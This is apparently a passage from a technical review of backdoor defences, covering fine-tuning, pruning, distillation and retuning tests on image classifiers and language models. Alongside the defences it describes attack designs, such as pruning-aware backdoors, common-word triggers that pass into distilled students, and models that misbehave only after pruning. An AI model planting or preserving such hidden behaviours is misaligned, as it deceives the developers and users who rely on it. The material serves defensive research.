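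Their full method, feature shift tuning, also starts from a random last layer w and trains all the weights to minimise

L_clean + α (w · w_ori), subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

Here w_ori is the last layer of the backdoored model, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product w · w_ori is large when the new and old layers point the same way, so the penalty turns the new layer away from the old one. Training shifts the features of clean images to match the new layer, because the network still has to classify those images correctly. The data contains no triggered images, so nothing keeps their features aligned with the target class. The constraint on the length of w stops training from lowering the penalty indefinitely by growing w in the opposite direction.

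The table averages the results for the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, where the standard methods fail.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Linear probing | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Random last layer, then fine-tune everything | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Random last layer, frozen, then train the rest | 91.8% | 15.1% |
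| Feature shift tuning | 93.3% | 0.4% |

Feature shift tuning took 10 epochs and kept the attack success rate (ASR) under 2% overall, even with 50 clean images. It also cut the ASR of Adaptive-Blend, an attack built to tangle clean and backdoor features, from 83% to 1.4%. In a network whose classifier has several layers, however, the method failed until the researchers applied it to all of those layers.

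### Higher learning rates

A simpler way to move the weights further is to raise the learning rate. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found that in one set of tests the ASR stayed high after 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, fell gradually at 0.001 and dropped sharply within one epoch at 0.1. The highest rate also reduced clean accuracy. Their "super-fine-tuning" therefore cycles the rate between 0.0003 and 0.1 for the first several epochs, so that the high rates remove the backdoor and the low rates restore clean accuracy. It then lowers the maximum rate to 0.001 for the remaining epochs.

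The fine-tuning a defender needs depends on how they use the model. If they adapt a backdoored encoder (a network that turns images into features for other tasks) to a new task by fine-tuning all of it, ordinary fine-tuning is enough. In one such test, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.8% to 12.7% in one epoch. If they retrain a classifier on a different set of classes, ordinary fine-tuning removes most of the backdoor, and super-fine-tuning removes more in fewer epochs. If they keep the model's original task, ordinary fine-tuning often fails. The Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning cut it to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. That is about as low as ASR goes, since even a clean ten-class model assigns roughly a tenth of all images to the target class.

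The title of Sha and colleagues' paper overstates what their experiments show. They poisoned 10% of the data in every attack, so they never tested the low poisoning rates at which fine-tuning does worst. Min and colleagues tried raising the learning rate at low poisoning rates, though only to 0.03, and saw a slight improvement against Blended and an unacceptable loss of accuracy. Sha and colleagues' main results for the original task also used a clean copy of the entire training set. With a tenth of that data, Blended on CIFAR-10 kept an ASR of 95%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors even with the smaller set, but clean accuracy on the Blended CIFAR-10 model fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

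### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu, Wei and colleagues looked for a way to move the right weights further without raising the learning rate. When they fine-tuned the Blended model, the gradients were tiny and no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others. Those neurons did stand out in one respect, which was that they tended to have larger weights. The researchers therefore adapted sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each step has three parts:

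1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of clean images.
2. Shift the weights temporarily in the direction that raises this loss. The shift for a weight w is proportional to w² times its gradient, and a constant ρ limits the overall size.
3. Compute a new gradient at the shifted weights and apply it to the original weights.

If two weights have the same gradient but one is 2 and the other is 0.1, the shift for the first is 400 times as large. The second gradient is then computed with the large weights far from their original values, so the update is no longer tiny and changes those weights most.

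Across ten attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, this method left an average ASR of 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and average clean accuracy was slightly higher than before the defence. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it left an ASR of 1.2% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

The method has performed worse at low poisoning rates. Min and colleagues wrote a simplified version because the original code was not yet public, and tested it mostly at rates of 5% and below. It left an average attack success rate of 22% on CIFAR-10, and 84% against the label-consistent attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate.

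### How much clean data, and what kind

Ordinary fine-tuning usually works better with more clean data, but the gain varies greatly between attacks. Zhu, Wei and colleagues varied the amount from 1% to 10% of the training set, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack (10% poisoning rate) | ASR, 1% clean data | ASR, 5% | ASR, 10% | Sharpness-aware, all three amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 6.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.3–1.6% |
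| WaNet (slight warping) | 9.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8–1.0% |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image) | 69.5% | 65.9% | 10.4% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Blended | 88.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 3.0–4.9% |
| SSBA | 94.9% | 90.0% | 65.3% | 1.5–2.8% |
| Trojan (optimised patch) | 99.7% | 35.5% | 99.6% | 2.5–4.4% |

Data size can't explain the results in the Trojan row, which suggests that fine-tuning runs can vary a great deal and that small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

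The source of the clean images matters too. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the amount at 5% and compared images the model had trained on, similar unseen images, brightened images, synthetic images and images from another dataset. It tested seven defences against seven attacks, all at a 10% poisoning rate. Images from the original training set preserved clean accuracy best, but ordinary fine-tuning on them worked poorly against attacks such as Blended. Unfamiliar images often removed more of the backdoor, probably because they moved the weights further, but the effect was erratic and the attack success rate sometimes rose. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that a backdoor in programming agents faded faster with fresh examples than with repeated ones.

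Fine-tuning on images from outside the original dataset can greatly reduce accuracy, however. After ordinary fine-tuning against the patch attack, clean accuracy was 88.7% with unseen CIFAR-10 images and 76.4% with images from the other dataset, while the ASR was below 2% in both cases. Wei and colleagues then adjusted each outside image slightly before fine-tuning, within a fixed limit, so that the backdoored model classified it more confidently. This raised accuracy to 85.1%, and the ASR stayed low. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images, the same adjustment raised accuracy after sharpness-aware fine-tuning from 15% to 40%, which is still far too low to be useful.

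### Forgetting first, then relearning

Selective Amnesia, the defence by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, makes the model forget nearly everything and then teaches it the ordinary task again. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Take 50 clean images (0.1% of the training set) and give each a random wrong label, with new labels every epoch. Train on them until accuracy on these images falls below 20%.
2. Take a separate set of correctly labelled images, 10% of the size of the training set in the main experiments. Train until accuracy returns to 97% of its original level.

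The mathematical argument treats the network as linear in its weights near the starting point. Training on a set of images X_F with labels y_F then changes the outputs on any other inputs X by a total of

Δ(X) = ‖ φ(X) φ(X_F)ᵀ [φ(X_F) φ(X_F)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ (y_F − f(X_F)) ‖²

Here φ gives the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, f(X_F) is the model's current output and λ is a small constant. The labels appear only in the last factor, the gap between label and output. For a well-trained model, this gap is almost zero when the labels are right and large when they are wrong. For a fixed set of images, random wrong labels therefore cause the most forgetting, and using them requires no knowledge of the trigger.

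The factor φ(X) φ(X_F)ᵀ measures how much the gradients for the two sets of inputs overlap. If triggered images had no overlap with clean ones, training on clean images with wrong labels would not affect the backdoor. In the second step, relearning the clean task also restores the model's old answers on inputs that overlap with the clean images. The method therefore needs enough overlap for the model to forget the backdoor, but not so much that relearning the clean task restores it.

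Most backdoors met both conditions. The researchers tested four networks on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, one that uses a reflection as the trigger and one that attaches a small trigger-detecting network to the classifier. The attack success rate fell from about 100% to between 1% and 4%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points. On handwritten digits and traffic signs, clean accuracy fell by up to 2.4 points. Relearning also needed far less data than training from scratch. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 72% accuracy, while the model that had forgotten and relearned reached 91%.

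Backdoors that overlap more with the ordinary task were harder to remove. Selective Amnesia left about 22% of the Adaptive-Blend backdoor. It did worst on "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that fool a model without having been planted. These started with an ASR of roughly 72% to 85%, of which 43% to 60% remained when the relearning images came from the original training set and 29% to 34% remained when the images were unseen. The researchers describe their method as suppression, since an attacker who poisons later training data can revive the backdoor.

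### A test on malware classifiers

Few studies have tested these defences on anything but images. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned backdoored malware detectors, which take a list of a program's properties as input, on clean data equal to 10% of the training set. It compared ordinary fine-tuning, linear probing, the two random-last-layer methods and feature shift tuning at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%.

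On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, the ASR stayed above 99% with each of the five methods. This is weak evidence of persistence, because the attacker had built the trigger from properties that really do suggest harmless software. A clean model that had never seen the poison also classified up to 90% of the triggered malware as harmless, so fine-tuning could perfectly restore clean behaviour and still leave the ASR near 90%.

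The second test is more informative. It used Android apps and a trigger that protects a single malware family, and a clean model had an attack success rate (ASR) of almost zero.

| Poisoning rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | Feature shift tuning | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 98.8% | 13.3% |
| 2% | 100% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 100% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed at every poisoning rate, as it had on images at 5% and below. Feature shift tuning, which had removed image backdoors at 0.5%, worked here only at 2% and above. When the clean data was only 1% of the training set, it could also fail at those higher rates.

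PBP, the researchers' own method, first trains a new network on the clean data while forcing its internal activation statistics to match those of the backdoored model. The neurons with the largest gradients during this training are suspected of carrying the backdoor. The defender then adds random noise to the backdoored model's weights and fine-tunes it, reversing the sign of the suspected neurons' updates at every other step. This lowered clean accuracy on the Android apps from about 98.6% to 96.8%. Most of the lost accuracy comes from harmless programs that the model now flags as malware, a serious drawback for a detector that scans mostly harmless files.

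### Larger vision models

Almost all of these numbers come from convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. Vision transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part, are now used for many of the same tasks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defences which work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on transformers.

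Min and colleagues implanted backdoors in a pretrained Swin transformer on Tiny ImageNet at poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5%. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 58%, far higher than on CIFAR-10. Replacing the last layer with random weights and fine-tuning the whole model left only 1.9%, compared with 44% on CIFAR-10, and feature shift tuning left 0.2%. These last two methods each lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, whereas feature shift tuning lowered it by 1 point on CIFAR-10.

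Ordinary fine-tuning also damages the accuracy of CLIP, an image-and-text model. *Neural Antidote* (2025) finds that existing defences for such models resist advanced attacks poorly and often degrade clean performance. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a purification method that worked well on a CLIP image encoder that the researchers had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. This result does not show how well the method would work at the lower poisoning rates that defeated fine-tuning in smaller networks.

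## Do pruning and distillation remove backdoors?

Pruning and distillation both remove many backdoors, but both can fail against an attacker who planned for them. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor, so it works best when the backdoor and the model's normal behavior use separate parts. Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model. If the teacher has an ordinary backdoor, a student trained on clean data usually doesn't pick it up, because the data contains almost nothing that triggers it.

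### Deleting the quiet neurons

Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered images activate neurons that stay dormant on clean ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this into a defence:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each deletion.
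3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The early deletions change nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate those neurons. The next deletions remove neurons that only the trigger activates, so the attack success rate (ASR) collapses while accuracy holds. Further deletions remove neurons that the ordinary task needs, and accuracy drops. A defender without the trigger can't measure ASR and has only accuracy to judge when to stop. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, ASR collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone.

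Pruning alone, stopped once accuracy had fallen by 4%, cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. It cut the rate from 77% to 13% in a recogniser of spoken digits and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

An attacker who expects the defender to prune the network can prune it first. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to use the same neurons as the ordinary task. The attacker then restores the deleted neurons as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them inactive, and the defender deletes these. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working.

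Fine-tuning on clean data can change a neuron that serves both the clean task and the backdoor, but it gives a dormant neuron no gradient, as with the trigger weight in the spam filter. The attacker therefore has to place the backdoor either in dormant neurons, which pruning removes, or in shared neurons, which fine-tuning can alter.

| Network | Attack | ASR, no defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
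|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Spoken digits | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures look worse partly because any wrong label counts as a successful attack there. The dormant-neuron explanation fits the traffic-sign results well but not the rest of the table. Under this explanation, fine-tuning alone should fail against the ordinary face backdoor, but it removed that backdoor completely. Fine-tuning should also work better against the pruning-aware speech attack than against the ordinary one, but it worked slightly worse.

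Fine-pruning did much worse in later tests by other groups. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) applied it to a small image network using 5% of the clean training data. Across six attacks, the average ASR was 67% after fine-pruning, compared with 37% after fine-tuning alone. For the BadNets patch, the ASR after fine-pruning was 99.7%. They suspect that the network's last convolutional layer has too few neurons for any to be used only by the backdoor.

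### Finding neurons by disturbing them

Low activity is only a rough sign that a neuron belongs to a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look instead for neurons that do the most damage when their weights change slightly. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, then search within a small limit for the δ and ξ that most increase the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks failed more easily than a clean one, and they mostly misclassified images as the attacker's target label, although no image contained the trigger.

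For example, suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted input of 2 from a clean image and has a bias of −2.1. The total is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 2.8 − 1.26 = 1.54, which activates the neuron. An active backdoor neuron raises the target class's score enough to override the normal prediction when the trigger is present, so the clean image now gets the attacker's label too.

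To decide which neurons to delete, Wu and Wang give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 and minimise

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

where w and b are the weights and biases, L is the loss on clean data, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by its own number, and the maximum is over δ and ξ. The first term keeps the masked network accurate and the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance. Neurons whose masks end up below a threshold are deleted, with no fine-tuning afterwards. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and little data is enough. The table gives averages over six attack settings on CIFAR-10, where the defender had 500 clean images.

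| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate reduced the attack success rate almost as much as adversarial neuron pruning did, but it lowered accuracy by 7 points. For the Blended attack, the success rate was 65% after fine-pruning and 0.5% after adversarial neuron pruning.

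### Pruning language models

Pruning is harder to apply to a language model than to an image classifier, because a backdoor can change a whole response and not just a label from a short list. Most methods for pruning language models also aim for speed and ignore safety. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested six ways of choosing which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) to remove without knowing the trigger. Choosing by gradient worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while the strategies based on reinforcement learning and on Bayesian uncertainty held up better when it was a writing style.

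The strongest reported result comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They studied backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests and found that words other than the planted trigger often activate them, so a defender may not need the real trigger. Their method searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful prompt much as it processes a harmless one, then identifies and deletes the neurons most tied to this effect. Across six open models, deleting 0.1% of the neurons cut ASR by more than 95% in relative terms (a 95% cut would take an ASR of 70% down to 3.5%), and the models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average.

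Li, Han and colleagues also conclude that the trigger's position hardly matters, but in their tests one backdoor's success rate in Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 66% to 18% when the trigger moved from the start of the prompt to the end.

The search for a substitute trigger could also fail. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and tried to recover the triggers. Three gradient-based search methods never found one. Instead, they found strings that jailbreak the model, meaning that they get past its refusals by another route. The researchers' analysis of the weights suggests that jailbreaks and backdoors work differently inside the model, so a defender who prunes the neurons behind a jailbreak string might leave the backdoor intact. Testing about 24,000 tokens one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers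 had put the true trigger on the list.

Deleting the parts of a language model that detect a backdoor's trigger may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. Features in the attention and feed-forward layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the language change. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, could stop it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that some of the attention heads that respond to such triggers also represent the output language in normal use. These heads are active on clean text, so a method that deletes components with little activity there would keep them.

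Editing a direction in the weights avoids some of these problems. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a single direction can represent a backdoor in a language model, but that this direction overlaps with the one for ordinary refusals, so deleting it outright makes the model less safe. The paper's method removes the backdoor direction layer by layer but keeps the part used for refusals. Across six attacks and two model families, it left the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, but the defender needs some information about the trigger.

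Pruning can even switch on hidden behaviour. *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, a 2025 paper, describes an attack in which the attacker adjusts a set of "repaired" weights so that a language model behaves well until someone prunes it. Before pruning, the models misbehaved about as rarely as normal ones. After pruning, they complied with harmful requests up to 96% of the time and inserted the attacker's content up to 99.5% of the time. This isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, since nothing in the input triggers it, but a developer who prunes a downloaded model to make it faster could activate it by accident.

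### What a student learns from a backdoored teacher

A developer can distil a language model in two ways. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated. In logit distillation, the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started with six backdoored Llama 2 teachers that answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. They distilled each one into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student, using the teacher's logits on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93%. Every student's was below 6%, and at most 3 points above its rate without the trigger. Five of the six tests show little because the teachers' backdoors were weak, but the strongest backdoor also fell from 93% to 2%. The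 triggers were strings that hardly ever appear in Alpaca, so the students got almost no information about them.

They then built a trigger that would carry over to the student, made of three words that are each common in the data the developer is likely to use but rarely appear together. The teacher misbehaves only when all three are present, so its responses to ordinary prompts look normal. However, each word alone slightly raises the probability of the hidden behaviour. Suppose that the first word of a bad response has a probability of 0.1% on most prompts and 2% on prompts with one trigger word. The teacher's sampled responses would start with that word on only about one in 50 prompts with a trigger word, but logit distillation would train the student on the raised probability for all of them.

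With the trigger chosen from Alpaca and distillation on Alpaca, De Muri and colleagues measured the following:

| Teacher → student | Hidden behaviour | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Student without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | Answers in French | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B → clean Llama 2 7B | Answers in French | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Answers in French | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |
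| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | Answers harmful requests | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B → clean Llama 2 7B | Answers harmful requests | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Answers harmful requests | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |

The French backdoor transferred cleanly. The Mistral student in the last row has no backdoor. Distillation weakened its refusals, so it answers harmful requests as often without the trigger as with it. When the researchers removed every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word and then gradually put the examples back, the backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more of them. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact dataset, although a trigger chosen from mathematics problems worked poorly on other kinds of data.

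The distillation method matters as much as the trigger. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a backdoor that makes them refuse ordinary requests, using the same kind of common-word trigger. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. After sequence distillation on 3,000 ordinary prompts, the four students refused 0% to 3%. After logit distillation on the same prompts, the two students the same size as their teachers refused 69% and 85.5%, and the two smaller students refused 19% and 56.5%. Most of these experiments used a single training run.

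Rare triggers also carried over to some extent. One nonsense word produced a 41.5% refusal rate in the larger Gemma student, far above anything De Muri and colleagues saw with rare strings. Refusing is probably easier to pass on than answering harmful requests, and the two studies also counted successes differently. Mansurov and colleagues had another model judge whether each response was a refusal. When they counted only exact copies of the teacher's refusal sentence, every student scored 0%, including the one that the judge had scored at 85.5%.

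Attacks on image classifiers follow a similar pattern. *INK* (2023) reports that four ordinary backdoors mostly failed to reach the student, while its own, triggered by a natural property of images, succeeded about as often in the student as in the teacher. *BackWeak* (2025) hides the backdoor in small shifts of the teacher's answers to normal images, and describes such transfer to the student as delicate when the attacker doesn't know the student's data.

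### Triggers in the student's own data

All of these students learned from clean prompts. If an attacker can also add triggered prompts to the distillation data, even a simple rare trigger transfers to the student. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, implanted a backdoor that made teacher models refuse when the prompt contained the letters "tq". They then used 3,000 prompts to distill these teachers, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, into students of 0.5 to 1 billion. With no triggered prompts in the data, the students didn't respond to the trigger. With 150 triggered prompts, each ending in "tq", students from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families refused 95% to 97% of prompts containing the trigger.

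However, the teacher was often unnecessary. Llama and Gemma students trained on the same 150 examples without a teacher refused 87% to 93% of the time. Only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher, and it refused about 10% of the time without one. Checking the teacher for backdoors would therefore not have protected the Llama or Gemma students. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for images, where a clean teacher and poisoned distillation images produced a backdoored student.

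The student's backdoor can also differ from the teacher's. The Gemma teachers refused 44% to 89% of the time when "tq" appeared in the middle of the prompt, but their students did so only 10% to 14% of the time, because the students' training data always had "tq" at the end. A developer who tested a student only with "tq" in the middle could wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

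### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. For example, a teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs that contain nothing but numbers, and fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on them without the instruction. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

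The student has to start from the same model as the teacher, and a short calculation suggests why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights. If the model is close to linear around θ₀, the teacher's output on an input x differs from the student's by ∇f(x) · Δ. One step of training the student to match that output, with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, changes its weights by

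η (∇f(x) · Δ) ∇f(x)

The inner product of this step with Δ is η (∇f(x) · Δ)², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher along Δ, whatever x is about. This isn't guaranteed for a student that starts from different weights. The step helps an attacker only if the gradient on the unrelated data overlaps with the weights that carry the trait, so transfer can be weak or absent.

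A backdoor is a harder test than a favourite animal, since the student has to learn both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. The teachers did so 95.5% of the time, and never for male names. Each teacher then wrote number sequences, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from about 90,000 of them by logit distillation. This data contained no names or French, whereas the training prompts in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment included the trigger name. The three students answered in French after a female name 23.5% of the time on average (range 15% to 39%), and never after a male name or no name.

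Sequence distillation passed on the same backdoor with 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. The student's rate peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof, and several of their choices favoured transfer. They kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, and they restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which few developers would do.

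Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open models depends heavily on how the student is trained and prompted. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank is the size of the trained addition) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with matching prompts and 13% with an empty system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. A developer who distils into a different base model, or trains all the weights, probably faces little risk from this route.

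### Distillation as a defence

A defender can also use distillation to repair a backdoored model, which then plays the part of the student. Neural attention distillation, the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues, has two steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on a small set of clean images. This copy becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed.
2. Fine-tune the original backdoored network on the same images, with an extra penalty wherever its attention maps differ from the teacher's.

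An attention map here shows which regions of an image activate a layer most strongly. It is the sum of the squared activations over all the layer's channels, scaled to unit length. The student minimises

L_clean + β Σ ‖A_teacher − A_student‖

where the sum is over three groups of layers, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

With 5% of the clean training data, distillation cut the average attack success rate over six attacks from 99% to 7.2%, compared with 37% for fine-tuning alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%, about the same drop as with fine-tuning. The gain is surprising because the teacher is itself a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network and may still have part of the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues also set the distillation weight β separately for each attack, which would be harder for a defender who doesn't know the attack.

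Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that attention distillation still leaves a noticeable attack success rate, and that they got better results by also matching the relations between different attention maps. For pretrained image encoders, *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) finds that a fine-tuned teacher and an attention-based loss give the best balance between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy.

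Language models have similar defences. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) avoids a compromised teacher by training a small BERT model on clean data and using it to guide the larger poisoned model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the poisoned model as the teacher, but only after the defender has identified the trigger. The teacher receives each prompt without the trigger, and the student learns to match its answer whether or not the trigger is present. The poisoned model can serve as the teacher because it behaves normally on clean prompts. A low ASR after any of these repairs, or after pruning, may mean only that the backdoor is suppressed rather than removed.

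## Is an erased backdoor gone or only suppressed?

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero means that the attacker's trigger no longer works, but the model may still be close to responding to it. Suppose the spam filter passes only emails that score above zero. The attacker left the weights at w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 10, and a defender then shrank w₂ to 3. Spam with the trigger word now scores −4 + 3 = −1, so the filter blocks all of it. Its ASR is zero, the same as that of a filter trained without any poison, where w₂ = 0.

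If both filters are then trained on triggered spam labelled as legitimate, the purified filter starts to pass triggered spam sooner than the clean one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and w₁ held fixed, this takes about 16 steps for the purified filter and about 50 for the clean one. Comparing them after 20 steps would therefore reveal the leftover backdoor, but by 60 steps both would be compromised. A reasonable standard for removal is that the purified model relearns the backdoor no faster than a model that never had it learns it.

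### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, made this comparison on image classifiers. One of the defences they tested was feature shift tuning, which some of the same researchers had proposed a year earlier. Their retuning test has three steps:

1. Purify a backdoored network until its ASR is close to zero.
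2. Fine-tune it for 5 epochs on about 1,000 training images, a few of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label.
3. Measure the ASR again, and compare it with the ASR of a clean network after the same fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-10 the "few" were between one and ten images, less than 1% of the poisoned images used to implant the backdoor. The researchers kept the number this low because ten images with the patch trigger would have raised the ASR of a clean network considerably, making the comparison meaningless. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate.

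| Starting network | Average ASR before retuning | Patch, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | Label-consistent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
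| Training on reconstructed triggers | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Before retuning, a network treated with feature shift tuning looked as good as one never trained on poisoned data. Retuning it on 1,000 images, only one of them a Blended image, raised its ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. Across the study's datasets, networks and poisoning rates, retuning restored about 82% ASR on average after pruning and 85% after feature shift tuning.

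There were exceptions. At a 1% poisoning rate, the pruned network's attack success rate for Blended stayed at 0.8% after retuning. In another network, DenseNet-161, sharpness-aware fine-tuning kept the label-consistent attack's success rate to 12%.

### Exact purification

The last row of the table, exact purification, is a reference point rather than a practical defence because it assumes that the defender knows the trigger. The defender adds the trigger to 10% of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the network for 20 epochs. In the spam filter, this gives w₂ the gradient that clean emails never provide. Triggered spam labelled as spam pushes w₂ down, and triggered legitimate emails labelled as legitimate push it up. With equal numbers of each, the two effects balance at w₂ = 0.

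After exact purification, retuning raised the average ASR only from 1.3% to 2.2%, while the clean network's rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. Thorough removal is therefore possible, at least for these four attacks, but correct labels are not enough without the correct trigger. With the defence that reconstructs a trigger and trains on it with correct labels, the average ASR rose back to 92%, because the reconstruction misses some of what the network learned.

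### The line back to the backdoored weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, a way of asking whether two trained networks lie in the same low-error region, or basin, of weight space. If W₀ holds the backdoored weights and W₁ the purified ones, the networks on the straight line between them have weights

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

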